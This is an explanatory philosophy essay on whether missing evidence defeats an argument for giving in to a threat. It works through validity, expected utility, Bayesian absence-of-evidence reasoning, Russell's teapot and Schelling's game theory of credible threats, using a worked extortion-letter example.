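# Does a lack of evidence for a threat refute the argument for acting on it?

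## Valid and sound arguments, and what evidence can change

A threat argument says that you should comply with a demand because the expected harm of refusing is greater than the harm of complying. In everyday cases, the threat comes from a blackmailer or robber whom the victim can see. Philosophers and decision theorists have taken more interest in stranger cases. In Pascal's mugging, a passer-by with no credentials asks for your wallet and describes stakes so large that even a tiny chance of them seems to outweigh what you would lose. In Roko's basilisk, an argument from 2010, the threat comes from a future superintelligence that might punish those who foresaw it and did not help create it.

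The natural reply to arguments like these is that there is no evidence for the threat. People who say this may mean that the reasoning contains a mistake, that it starts from a false claim, or only that nobody has given grounds for believing it. Telling these complaints apart requires some vocabulary.

### Validity and soundness

In logic, an argument consists of claims, called premises, and a conclusion they are supposed to support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the standard definitions. An argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. The encyclopedia gives an example of a valid but unsound argument: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold can travel through time, so all toasters can travel through time. Both premises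 are false, but if they were true, the conclusion would have to be true too. You can see this without checking any facts about toasters, because every argument of the form "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C" is valid.

An argument can also be invalid when its premises and conclusion are all true. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, the premises are that every pope lives at the Vatican and that John Paul II lives there, and the conclusion is that he is a pope. All three statements were true in his lifetime, but the argument is invalid because it has the same form as "all basketballs are round; the Earth is round; therefore the Earth is a basketball."

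In ordinary speech, a "valid argument" often means a reasonable one. The term has a different meaning here, and mixing the two causes a good deal of confusion about threats.

### Probability and expected utility

Threat arguments usually assign a probability to a harm rather than claim that it will happen, and "probability" can mean more than one thing. Your credence in a claim is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which you believe it. The claim's evidential probability is the degree to which a given body of evidence supports it, whatever anyone believes. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024) give an example in *Belief about Probability* where these can differ. Somebody tosses a fair coin to decide whether a second toss will use a coin with two heads or a coin with two tails, and you know only that. The second coin can only land one way, so the objective probability of heads is either 0 or 1. Your credence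 could be any number from 0 to 1, since it is a fact about your psychology. The evidential probability of heads is ½.

John Maynard Keynes (1921) argued in the first chapter of his book on probability that every proposition is true or false, but is probable only relative to some body of knowledge, just as a place is distant only relative to another place. He also held that once you have settled which facts you are reasoning from, how strongly they support a claim does not depend on your opinion.

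Philosophers still dispute what evidential probabilities are. In *Probability and Danger* (2009), Timothy Williamson takes the evidence to be what is known. He also denies that evidential probability is anyone's credence, even a perfectly rational being's, because such a being would know that it reasons perfectly and so could never have the same evidence as us. Eder replies in *Evidential Probabilities and Credences* that we can link evidential probability to credence without the ideal being, by reading it as the credence one *ought* to have. For threat arguments, what matters is that on both accounts a person can sincerely assign a threat a probability of one in a thousand and be wrong, because the evidence supports a much lower one.

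Expected utility combines probabilities with stakes. Utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is. To find the expected utility of an act, you multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU(act) = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + … + pₙ × uₙ

In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson illustrate expected utility with a bet on a fair coin that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Taking the bet has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5, and declining has 0, so someone who cares only about the money should take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes the rule "maximise expected utility" as part of the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, though critics deny that a rational person must always follow it.

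### The threat argument and the letter

With these pieces the threat argument looks like this:

1. You must either refuse or comply, and refusing carries a probability p of a harm of size H.
2. Complying removes that risk at a cost c, and nothing else depends on the choice.
3. p × H is greater than c.
4. You ought to choose the act with the greatest expected utility.
5. Therefore, you ought to comply.

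The argument is valid. By premise 1, refusing brings a loss of H with probability p and no loss otherwise, so its expected utility is −(p × H). By premise 2, the expected utility of complying is −c. By premise 3, −c is greater than −(p × H), so by premise 4 one should comply.

Without the qualifying clauses in premises 1 and 2, the conclusion would not follow. You might have a cheaper way to remove the risk, such as going to the police, or paying might invite a second demand.

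Suppose a stranger sends you a letter demanding 50 units of some currency and threatening you with a loss of 100,000 if you do not pay. Assume that you value each unit equally and that the probability of the loss, if you refuse, is 0.001.

| | The stranger would carry out the threat (0.001) | The stranger would not (0.999) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | −100,000 | 0 | −100 |
| Pay | −50 | −50 | −50 |

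Refusing has an expected loss of 100 and paying costs 50, so the conclusion is that you should pay. This result depends heavily on p. The two acts tie when p is 50/100,000, or 0.0005. Below that, premise 3 is false and refusing is better. At p = 0.0001, for instance, the expected loss from refusing is 10, which is less than the 50 it costs to pay.

### What evidence can change

No discovery could make this argument invalid. The technical reason, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, is that deductive consequence is monotonic, meaning that if a set of premises entails a conclusion, any larger set that includes those premises entails it too. If you learn that the stranger is in prison, you can add that fact to the list above as a sixth line and the conclusion still follows from premises 1 to 4, but you no longer believe all four. The philosopher John Pollock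 gives the general rule in his own *Defeasible Reasoning*, which is that you cannot rationally deny the conclusion of a deductive argument without denying at least one premise. So anyone who answers a threat argument by pointing to a lack of evidence needs to say which premise it weakens, and how.

Whether a lack of evidence can make a premise false depends on what the premise is about. "The stranger will cause the loss if you refuse" is a claim about the world, so it is true or false regardless of what evidence anyone has. A real extortionist may leave no trace beyond one envelope. Missing evidence can make the claim less likely but not false, and how much less likely depends on whether a real threat would have left something to find.

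"On your evidence, the probability of the loss is 0.001" is a different sort of claim, because its truth depends partly on what your evidence is. If your evidence changes, the claim can go from true to false even though the stranger's plans stay the same. If p in the threat argument is an evidential probability, the same is true of premise 3, so a lack of evidence can make that premise false without showing that there is no threat.

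Suppose that on Monday your evidence supports a p of 0.001, and that on Tuesday you learn about the prison sentence and p drops to 0.0001. For Keynes, Monday's figure is still correct relative to Monday's evidence, just as a town you have now reached really was three miles away when you set out. Buchanan and Dogramaci disagree, at least about how you should talk. They think you should judge every claim about probability by the evidence you have now, including claims that you made earlier and were rational to make, so on Tuesday you should call Monday's figure incorrect. The dispute doesn't affect the decision, because on either view you should not pay on Tuesday.

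If p were merely a credence, a frightened person with a credence of 0.01 in the loss would have an expected loss of 1,000 even if he had no evidence for the threat. The argument would then amount to advice to act on your fears, however you came by them. A defender of expected utility will want to say that such a person made a mistake before he started calculating. Traditional Bayesians, who treat the degree as part of the attitude of believing, can call his credence irrational, while Buchanan and Dogramaci, who hold that a credence just is a belief about evidential probability, can call it false.

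### Four verdicts on an argument

"There is no evidence for that" can express any of four verdicts, and people slide between them without noticing.

One objection to an argument is that it is invalid, meaning that its conclusion does not follow from its premises. A lack of evidence about the world can never establish this. Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument for betting on God's existence, faces this objection when it is set out with an infinite reward, as it usually is. Hájek and Jackson explain that any positive probability multiplied by infinity is still infinity, so a person who flips a coin and wagers on God only if it lands heads also has an infinite expected utility. The premises therefore don't show that wagering outright is better than flipping the coin, and the argument is invalid. Replacing infinity with a sufficiently large finite number repairs it. The letter avoids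 the problem because its stakes are finite. If you flip a coin and pay only on heads, your expected loss is half of 50 plus half of 100, which is 75, more than the 50 you lose by simply paying.

Another verdict is that a premise is false, which makes the argument unsound. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns, you cannot reject a conclusion just because one argument for it is flawed. If premise 4 were false, for example, you might still have a reason to hand over the 50, such as owing it to the stranger. Premise 3 is unusual because showing that it is false can also refute the conclusion. If the other premises are true and p × H is *less* than c, refusing has the greater expected utility, so you ought to refuse.

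A third possibility is that a premise is unsupported, meaning that the person making the argument has given no adequate reason to accept it. A figure of 0.001 chosen without any basis is unsupported, though it might be right. A premise can have adequate support without being proved. Keynes observed that we allow statements to be "unproved, without, for that reason, being unfounded", and most reasonable beliefs are of this kind.

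Finally, it may be that nobody knows whether the argument is sound. One speaker's failure to show that it is sound doesn't establish this, since your neighbour may have no grounds for thinking the letter-writer dangerous while the police know that he is. Conversely, a premise can have decent support without anyone knowing that it is true. The evidence may also fail to fix a precise probability. Buchanan and Dogramaci allow for this, and mention the chance that it will be raining in Paris in exactly 100 years. If your evidence about the letter narrowed p only to between 0.0001 and 0.01, the expected loss would be between 10 and 1,000. The price of 50 is inside that range, so the evidence would not settle whether premise 3 is true.

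### Rebutting and undercutting

Pollock's work helps distinguish a false premise from an unsupported one. The threat argument is deductive, but people's reasons for believing its premises usually are not. You think the stranger may be dangerous because of what you read in the letter, which could be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* describes such reasoning as inductively valid when the premises make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. Pollock calls it defeasible, meaning that it can justify a belief but further information can remove that justification.

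New evidence can defeat a reason for a conclusion in two ways. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An *undercutting* defeater attacks the link between the reason and the conclusion, without giving any reason to think the conclusion is false. In Pollock's example of undercutting, an ornithologist named Herbert tells you that not all swans are white. Simon, whom you trust, then tells you that Herbert is incompetent. You should stop relying on Herbert, but you have not learned that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident.

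News that the letter's writer has died would be a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to think that no loss will follow. If you learned instead that a fraudster prints these letters by the thousand and posts them to random addresses, regardless of whether anyone could carry out the threat, that would be an undercutting defeater. It would remove the letter as a reason to think that you are in danger without showing that you are safe, so you would have roughly as much reason to worry as before the letter arrived.

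Before the post arrived, however, p was very low. If the probability of losing 100,000 for failing to pay a given stranger 50 was then one in a million, the expected loss was 0.1, and premise 3 is plainly false. So the discovery about the fraudster only undercuts your reason for a claim about the world ("this stranger is dangerous"), but it rebuts the claim about evidential probability that the threat argument needs. Some critics say that missing evidence makes the premise false and others that it merely leaves the premise unsupported, but they may be talking about two different premises.

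Scott Sturgeon has argued, against Pollock, that undercutting works only together with a further belief about what your original belief is based on. On his view, learning that the letters were mass-produced would not undercut your worry unless you realised that the letter was your reason for it. Casullo (2016), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, defends Pollock. We can use the distinction here whichever of them is right, since anyone weighing up a threatening letter knows what the worry is based on.

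A defeater that only gives you reason to withhold belief in a threat does not defeat the argument for acting on it. Pollock says that when two equally reliable people tell you that it is raining and that it is not, you should withhold belief. You could likewise respond to the letter by believing neither that the stranger is dangerous nor that he is harmless. But the threat argument requires only a probability above 0.0005, and your evidence can easily support one even if you have no settled opinion about the stranger. Pollock himself says that in a lottery with a million tickets, you should not conclude that your ticket will lose, only that it is very unlikely to win. To defeat the argument through premise 3, the lack of evidence has to lower p far enough, and how far it can lower p depends on what you would have expected to find if the threat were real.

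## When finding no evidence counts against a threat

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, proves that under fairly weak assumptions, looking for evidence of something and finding none is itself evidence that it doesn't exist. Under those assumptions, if you investigate the stranger who sent the letter and find nothing, you have less reason to pay than before. This contradicts the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which is popular among scientists and also used by politicians. In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, applied it to the failure of United Nations inspectors to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

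### The basic result

Let H be the hypothesis that the threat is real, and let E be an observation that would support it, such as the discovery that the stranger has ruined other people who refused to pay. P(H) stands for the probability of H before you look, P(H|E) for its probability given that you observe E, and ¬E for looking and failing to observe E. Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

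E therefore raises the probability of H whenever E is more likely if H is true than if H is false.

Before you look, you know that you will end up with either E or ¬E. The probability you start with has to be an average of the two that you might end up with, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|¬E) × P(¬E)

P(H) is the average of P(H|E) and P(H|¬E), weighted by the chance of each outcome, so if P(H|E) is above P(H), P(H|¬E) must be below it. Suppose P(H) starts at 0.3 and you have a 0.2 chance of observing E, which would raise it to 0.7. That outcome contributes 0.14 to the average. The other 0.16 has to come from the 0.8 chance of finding nothing, so finding nothing must lower the probability of H to 0.2. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the argument in this form in his essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*.

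To see how far the probability falls, it is easier to work with odds, which are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds of H after finding nothing = odds of H before × P(¬E|H) / P(¬E|¬H)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a search finds nothing if the threat is real, divided by the probability that it finds nothing if there is no threat. The closer the ratio is to 0, the more finding nothing counts against the threat. At a ratio of 1, it doesn't count at all.

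### Investigating the letter

In the letter example, paying 50 to avoid a loss of 100,000 is the better choice as long as p, the probability of the loss, is above 0.0005. Initially, p is 0.001. Suppose you hire an investigator and she finds nothing. Assume she never raises false alarms, so she is certain to find nothing if there is no threat.

If she would expose a real threat nine times in ten, she would miss it one time in ten, and the likelihood ratio is 0.1. By Bayes' theorem, the new value of p is

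(0.001 × 0.1) / (0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 1) ≈ 0.0001

If an investigator would expose a real threat only one time in ten, finding no evidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, and the ratio is 1 if the investigator could never expose anything.

| Chance of exposing a real threat | Likelihood ratio of finding nothing | p afterwards | Expected loss from refusing | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10 | Refuse |
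| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 90 | Pay |
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 100 | Pay |

If the good investigator finds nothing, premise 3 of the threat argument (that the expected loss is greater than the cost of paying) becomes false, so the argument for paying is still valid but no longer sound. If the poor investigator finds nothing, the expected loss is slightly lower, but premise 3 is still true and the argument still holds. If the useless investigator finds nothing, the expected loss and the argument are unchanged.

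For this letter, one investigator finding nothing is enough reason not to pay only if that investigator would expose a real threat at least slightly more than half the time. Several poor investigators finding nothing can be as informative as one good investigator finding nothing. If each has an independent one-in-ten chance of exposing a real threat, six of them finding nothing lowers the expected loss only to about 53, so you should still be willing to pay. If a seventh also finds nothing, the expected loss falls to about 48, and you should no longer be willing to pay.

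How much a repeated search adds depends heavily on whether it is independent of the first. Suppose the good investigator misses one real extortionist in ten because one in ten leaves no trace. Sending her out again would then achieve nothing, and p would stay at about 0.0001 however often she went. The chance of exposing a real threat may also be lower than it looks. Police reports of threats carried out, for instance, would be little help in detecting an extortionist whose victims always pay.

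Even if every search is independent, n fruitless searches only multiply the odds by (1 − s)ⁿ, where s is the probability that a search would expose a real threat. Unless s is exactly 1, this factor is above zero for every finite n, so p never reaches zero. Ten fruitless searches by independent investigators as good as the first would bring p down to about one in ten trillion, which is negligible for a loss of 100,000. But if the letter had threatened a loss of more than about 500 trillion, the expected loss would again be greater than 50. This is why Pascal's mugger talks about such enormous stakes.

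### What the proof assumes

Stephens uses the example of somebody who looks for bear tracks in the snow around a cabin and sees none. His proof that this is evidence against a recent visit by a bear has three assumptions:

1. You are not already certain that there was a bear. (You must also give it some probability to begin with, since nothing can lower a probability of zero.)
2. You are more likely to see tracks if there was a bear than if there was not.
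3. You are using all of your evidence, including what you know about how tracks come and go.

To see why he needs the third assumption, suppose a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying at the cabin with you. Bears generally make tracks more likely, but with your friend there, you would expect clean snow whether or not a bear had come, so the clean snow isn't evidence either way. If you applied the general rule and forgot about your friend, you would wrongly count the snow as evidence against a bear.

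The second assumption also explains why you have to look. If you stay in bed, your chance of seeing tracks is about zero whether or not there is a bear, so not seeing them isn't evidence either way. Someone who says there is "no evidence" for a threat may have investigated it thoroughly or never thought about it before. On Stephens's account, only the person who investigated it thoroughly has gained any evidence against it.

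The investigator who never raises false alarms is a special case. If she exposed nine in ten real threats but also "exposed" half of all harmless letter-writers, the probability of finding nothing would be 0.1 when there was a threat and 0.5 when there wasn't. The likelihood ratio would be 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and p would fall only to about 0.0002. If she accused harmless people as often as dangerous ones, finding nothing would not change p at all.

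The philosopher Elliott Sober, who analysed the motto in 2009, gives another reason to consider the total evidence. When you fail to find what you were looking for, you usually find something else, and you should reason from the fullest description of what you found. Suppose the investigator searches the stranger's flat for a gun and finds an empty gun case. Taken alone, the fact that she found no gun would lower p, but the fuller description, that she found an empty gun case, may well raise it.

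If the investigator were certain to expose any real threat, we could use a deductive argument instead of probabilities. Stephens takes its form from Douglas Walton, who studies informal reasoning: if the claim were true, I would have evidence for it; I have no such evidence; so the claim is false. The argument is valid, but its first premise is rarely true of threats. Stephens warns that his proof doesn't show how much the probability falls, or whether you should disbelieve the claim after weighing everything else.

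### Fossils, and how much silence is worth

Sober used an example from evolutionary biology to work out how much missing evidence counts. If two species have a common ancestor, there should once have been creatures intermediate in form between them, and a fossil of such a creature would support common ancestry. It follows from the basic result that failing to find a fossil counts against common ancestry, as creationists like to say. Sober agrees, but thinks it counts very little, because fossils form rarely and expeditions miss most of them. He reads the motto as a harmless exaggeration of the truth that absent evidence is often very weak evidence.

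Finding a fossil can change the odds of common ancestry far more than finding none. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a particular intermediate form certainly existed if the species share an ancestor and had a 20% chance of existing if they do not. If it existed, the expedition has a 1% chance of finding a fossil of it. Finding one multiplies the odds of common ancestry by 0.01/0.002, which is 5. Finding none multiplies them by 0.99/0.998, or about 0.992, which barely changes them. If the expedition had a 90% chance of finding the fossil, finding none would multiply the odds by about 0.12.

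Michael Strevens thinks this reading makes the scientists who repeat the motto look rather disingenuous, since they would be saying something they know to be false. In *Objective Evidence and Absence* (2008), his reply to Sober, he suggests they mean that absent evidence is not *objective* evidence, where evidence is objective to the extent that investigators agree on the likelihood ratio. In the fossil example, they can agree on the ratio for a find even if they disagree about how good the expedition was, because the expedition's chance of finding the fossil appears on both the top and the bottom of the ratio and cancels out, leaving 5. When the expedition finds nothing, that chance doesn't cancel, so the ratio depends on opinions about where the creature lived, how often its bones would have fossilized, and whether anyone dug in the right place. Everyone can agree that the failure counts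 against the intermediate form, but not on how much, and Strevens argues that agreeing on the direction is worthless without some agreement about the amount.

This is a real problem for people arguing about a threat. If you think the investigator would expose nine in ten real threats and your neighbour thinks she would expose one in ten, you will both agree that her report lowers p but still disagree about whether to pay. But the problem is less serious than Strevens makes it sound, because a decision doesn't require an exact figure. Anyone who accepts the starting value of 0.001 and puts the investigator's chance of success anywhere between 0.6 and 0.95 will refuse to pay. Strevens also says he is interpreting the motto rather than defending it. He notes that on this view no amount of fruitless searching could count as scientific evidence that something doesn't exist unless it covered everywhere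 the thing could be, and he calls that a rather extreme doctrine.

The motto seems to come from geology. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces it to an 1895 article in which Thomas Sheppard credited it to a fellow geologist, Dugald Bell. Sheppard was answering a critic who thought that Danish pirates, rather than a glacier, had brought certain foreign rocks to England, because there was no ridge of glacial debris. Bell did not follow his own motto in 1897, when he argued that the sea had never covered a certain stretch of land because it "should have left traces of itself in innumerable localities" and had not. Both men could be right if a sea that size would leave far more traces than a glacier's edge.

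Brewer argues that probability cannot explain all uses of absent evidence. Some geologists date the start of plate tectonics to within the last billion years, because certain rocks that form when plates collide are almost entirely missing from older layers. Evidence from so long ago seldom survives, so its absence should count for little. Brewer thinks geologists are still right to treat it as evidence, because doing so pushes them to investigate how such rocks form and what destroys them. That may be a good reason to do more research, but it is not a reason to change p, which is what you need if you must answer the letter by Friday. Robert Stern, the geologist Brewer discusses most, also argues that the missing rocks would have survived if they had existed. If he is right, ordinary probability already explains why their absence matters.

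### How people judge arguments from ignorance

Logic textbooks have long listed the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy. The usual example is "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". Yet people accept "this drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects", at least if somebody has tested the drug. The psychologists Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that there is nothing wrong with the form of such arguments. The textbook examples are weak inductive arguments, but others of the same form can be strong.

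In an experiment, Oaksford and Hahn showed people short dialogues on two topics. Participants found an argument more convincing when the evidence was positive rather than negative, when it came from fifty tests rather than one, and when a character in the dialogue already believed the conclusion more strongly. Bayes' theorem gives the same pattern for many realistic tests.

Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, report two follow-up experiments at Cardiff University. In the first, 73 students and staff read dialogues about four topics, such as whether privatising public transport is beneficial. The researchers varied the source of the evidence (such as a research body or passers-by in a television street interview), whether the argument was positive or negative, and how strongly the listener already believed the claim ("fairly convinced"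 or only "sort of believed"). Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, how convinced the listener should now be.

| What the researchers varied | Mean rating | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the evidence | 5.58 (more reliable) | 3.21 (less reliable) |
| Positive or negative argument | 4.53 (positive) | 4.27 (negative) |
| Listener's earlier belief | 4.47 (stronger) | 4.32 (weaker) |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the reliability of the source mattered far more than whether the argument was negative.

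The ghost argument is also odd because it concludes that something exists from a lack of evidence *against* it. To show that even this can be reasonable, Hahn and colleagues imagine asking the organiser of a staff picnic whether your colleague Smith is coming. She answers that he hasn't said he's not. If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, you have learned nothing, but if everybody has, you can expect to see Smith.

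In the second experiment, 72 undergraduates rated arguments based on a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes and newspaper archives. Each participant saw one version of the argument for each topic. Arguments that something was true because the record did not deny it had an average rating of 3.36 out of 10. In the library case they scored 6.16, higher than the 4.0 for the ordinary negative argument that a book is absent because the catalogue does not list it.

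Experiments like these suggest that ordinary judgement roughly follows the factors in Bayes' theorem, though they can't establish how people *ought* to reason. On that account, someone who is unmoved by the ghost argument but reassured by a drug trial isn't being inconsistent. Hahn and colleagues consider the ghost argument weak because we have no test that would be likely to detect ghosts and because we thought ghosts improbable to start with.

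### When you have found no good argument

With many threats, what people say is missing is a good reason to believe in them, rather than a physical trace such as a gun or a fossil. Can the lack of a good argument also count against a claim? Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that it can, by treating good arguments as things that may or may not exist and that you may or may not have found. Their conditions are roughly these:

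- You are unsure how many good arguments for the claim exist.
- The more good arguments there are, the more probable the claim is.
- The more there are, the less likely it is that you would have failed to find one.
- If you knew how many there were, your own failure to find any would tell you nothing further about the claim.

The second and third conditions allow ties, but the proof also needs two possible numbers of arguments, each with nonzero probability, where the larger number makes the claim strictly more probable and your failure strictly less likely.

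Suppose, for simplicity, that either one good argument for the claim exists or none does, and that you think these equally likely. The claim has a probability of 0.8 if the argument exists and 0.1 if it doesn't, so you start at 0.45. You then think hard, in a way that would find the argument seven times in ten if it existed, and find nothing. The probability that the argument exists falls from 0.5 to about 0.23, and the probability of the claim falls from 0.45 to about 0.26. Finding nothing after five minutes' thought would have lowered the claim's probability much less, because you would probably have missed the argument even if it existed.

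One objection is that the same reasoning works in reverse. If you have also found no good argument *against* the claim, that failure should raise its probability, and the two failures may cancel out. Eva and Hartmann accept that this strongly restricts the reasoning, since somebody who counts only the missing arguments in favour is ignoring part of the evidence. They reply that people sometimes have beliefs about possible arguments for a claim but none about possible arguments against it. They also cite the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, who held that claims of existence are special. He thought that when we say someone has proved there are no green goblins, we normally mean only that there is no good reason to suppose there are any.

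Eva and Hartmann call Hanson's view controversial, and it doesn't fit the letter very well. You can easily imagine independent arguments that the letter is harmless, such as proof that the stranger is in prison, and if you have looked for them and found none, that failure counts too. Having no opinion about possible counterarguments is also different from having a reason to leave them out. Eva and Hartmann's result is most useful when people have searched hard for arguments on one side and few can be expected on the other.

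### The teapot

In 1952 the philosopher Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the Sun between the Earth and Mars, too small for the most powerful telescopes to reveal. He pointed out that nobody could disprove its existence, and that nobody would take this as a reason to believe in it. Russell's point was about who has to supply the evidence, but the teapot is also a good test of the Bayesian account.

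The telescopes would show nothing whether or not the teapot was there, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and seeing nothing is no evidence against it. We are still right to be almost certain that there is no teapot, partly because what we know about teapots and rockets is powerful evidence against it. A teapot needs some way of getting into space, and when Russell wrote, nobody had yet put anything into orbit. We also have no reason to favour a teapot over the many other things that might be floating between the planets.

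You could also stipulate that this teapot got there without leaving any trace on Earth. Then no search would count against it, but none would be needed, because such a teapot was extremely improbable before anyone looked. In the same way, a search can't refute a threat that you could never detect, but being undetectable doesn't make the threat any more probable. If someone wants your money because of such a threat, it matters where the value of p came from.

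### The ominous lack of sabotage

Some people even treat missing evidence as a sign that the threat is real. In February 1942, a few months after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the California politician Earl Warren testified at a congressional hearing about Japanese-Americans. When a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage, Warren answered that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and that "we are just being lulled into a false sense of security". The US government later interned Japanese-Americans on a huge scale. Yudkowsky takes the exchange from a book on decision-making by the psychologist Robyn Dawes.

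Yudkowsky's criticism directly applies the basic result. A "fifth column" of secret saboteurs might hold back for a while, but a population with no fifth column is even more likely to commit no sabotage. So the months without sabotage were evidence against a fifth column. Warren could not count both sabotage and its absence as evidence for a fifth column, because if sabotage would have raised the probability of one, a lack of sabotage had to lower it.

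But was Warren really claiming otherwise? One of the readers who replied to Yudkowsky's essay suggested that there were three hypotheses to consider: no saboteurs, disorganised saboteurs, and a disciplined organisation waiting for its moment. With three, quiet can count against saboteurs in general and in favour of the most dangerous kind. Here is an invented example:

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of no sabotage so far | Probability after |
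|---|---|---|---|
| No saboteurs | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| Disorganised saboteurs | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Disciplined organisation | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

The probability that there are saboteurs of some kind falls from 0.80 to 0.65, as the basic result requires, but the probability of a disciplined organisation rises from 0.30 to 0.47. If a coordinated strike would do ten times the damage of scattered sabotage, the expected damage has gone up. So a person can coherently find silence ominous. Because expected loss is probability multiplied by harm, a lower probability that some threat exists doesn't always mean a lower expected loss.

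This defence of Warren depends on the starting probabilities. With the chances in the table, a quiet winter makes a disciplined organisation more probable only if you began by thinking disorganised saboteurs at least one-seventh as likely as no saboteurs. Someone who started with 0.95 for no saboteurs, 0.04 for disorganised ones and 0.01 for an organisation should think both kinds of saboteur less likely after a quiet winter. Warren would have needed strong grounds for suspecting Japanese-Americans that were independent of the lack of sabotage.

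### Explaining away the silence

People who are attached to a hypothesis often adjust it after each failed search. When the investigator finds nothing, a believer in the threat might say that this was to be expected, because the stranger is a professional who covers his tracks. This reply replaces the original claim with a narrower one, even though it sounds like a defence of the original.

In the letter example, p began at 0.001. Suppose that this was made up of 0.0009 for a dangerous stranger who leaves traces and 0.0001 for one who leaves none, and that the investigator would be certain to find any traces. When she finds nothing, the first probability falls to zero. The believer is right that her report doesn't count against the stranger who leaves no traces, whose probability is still almost exactly 0.0001, but p is now no higher than that. If he still puts p at 0.001, he has moved the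 other 0.0009 to the stranger who leaves no traces without any evidence to justify it.

He could reasonably have ignored the investigator if he had said from the start that the stranger was certain to leave no traces, but he would also have needed a reason to give *that* stranger a probability of 0.001. If he counts a find as proof of danger and an empty search as proof of cunning, he can't learn from the investigator whether the stranger is dangerous, because, as Yudkowsky puts it, "if you are equally good at explaining any outcome you have zero knowledge."

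Explaining away a failed search is sometimes reasonable. The friend who covers up bear tracks is a good explanation for clean snow if you know he is there. Likewise, if the police tell you that the last five people convicted of sending such letters had destroyed their records, you should have expected the investigator to have trouble finding evidence, and her report should move you less. It doesn't matter much whether you hear this before or after she reports, as long as you have some reason to believe it besides her finding nothing.

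## Why a threat that works may leave no record

Being afraid of floods doesn't change the chance of one, but somebody has to decide to carry out a threat, and that decision depends on what the target does. The stranger who sent the letter wants 50 from you. If you pay, he has no further reason to ruin you, so you would never see him carry out his threat, even if it was real.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) reserves the word "threat" for an act that the threatener would rather not perform when the time comes. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot him is a threat, while telling him that you will call the police is only a warning, because you would want to call them anyway. The stranger's letter is a threat by this definition, because ruining you would take him time and money and might get him arrested. It therefore makes sense to ask why he would go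 through with it.

### Solving the game backwards

Suppose carrying out the threat would cost the stranger 500. He first decides whether to send the letter. You then pay or refuse, and if you refuse, he either carries out the threat or drops the matter.

| Outcome | Stranger | You |
|---|---|---|
| He sends no letter | 0 | 0 |
| You pay | +50 | −50 |
| You refuse and he punishes you | −500 | −100,000 |
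| You refuse and he drops it | 0 | 0 |

Game theorists solve a game like this by starting with the last decision, which is called backward induction. Once you have refused, the stranger loses 500 if he punishes you and nothing if he doesn't, so he won't punish you. You can predict this, so you refuse. Since he can predict your refusal, he has no reason to write. The threat is empty even though he could ruin you.

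Now suppose that before writing he gives 600 to an associate, who will keep it if you refuse and go unpunished, and will otherwise return it. If you refused, he would lose 600 by dropping the matter but only 500 by punishing you, so he would punish you. If you know about the deposit, you pay, and he gets 50 plus his 600 back. His threat has become credible, meaning he would have a reason to carry it out if you refused. A deposit of 400 wouldn't have worked, because he would rather lose 400 than 500.

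The stranger takes a risk by binding himself, since some people refuse even credible threats. He gains 50 from each person who pays and loses 500 on each who refuses, so the scheme is profitable only if fewer than one in eleven refuse.

### How to make a threat credible

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, says you can gain credibility by reducing your own freedom of action, changing your future payoffs, or manipulating risk. Schelling gives examples of each. A driver who is visibly going too fast to stop forces the other car to give way. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. A driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun can accelerate until both are in danger of a crash, and refuse to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window.

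The threatener may even suffer most. Schelling quotes a nineteenth-century history of India on the Bhats and Charans, revered bards who carried gold through country where a strong escort could not have protected it. If robbers approached, a bard would threaten to gash himself with a dagger and finally to stab himself in the heart. The robbers usually gave way because they feared the disgrace of causing his death.

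The philosopher Gregory Kavka thought that a rational stranger couldn't simply make up his mind to punish you without such a device. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), Kavka imagines a billionaire who will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money will arrive before the time for drinking, and you are free to change your mind once you have it. You know that by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Kavka concludes that you can't intend to drink the toxin, at least not without a trick such as hypnosis, because we can't intend whatever we like, just as we can't believe whatever we like.

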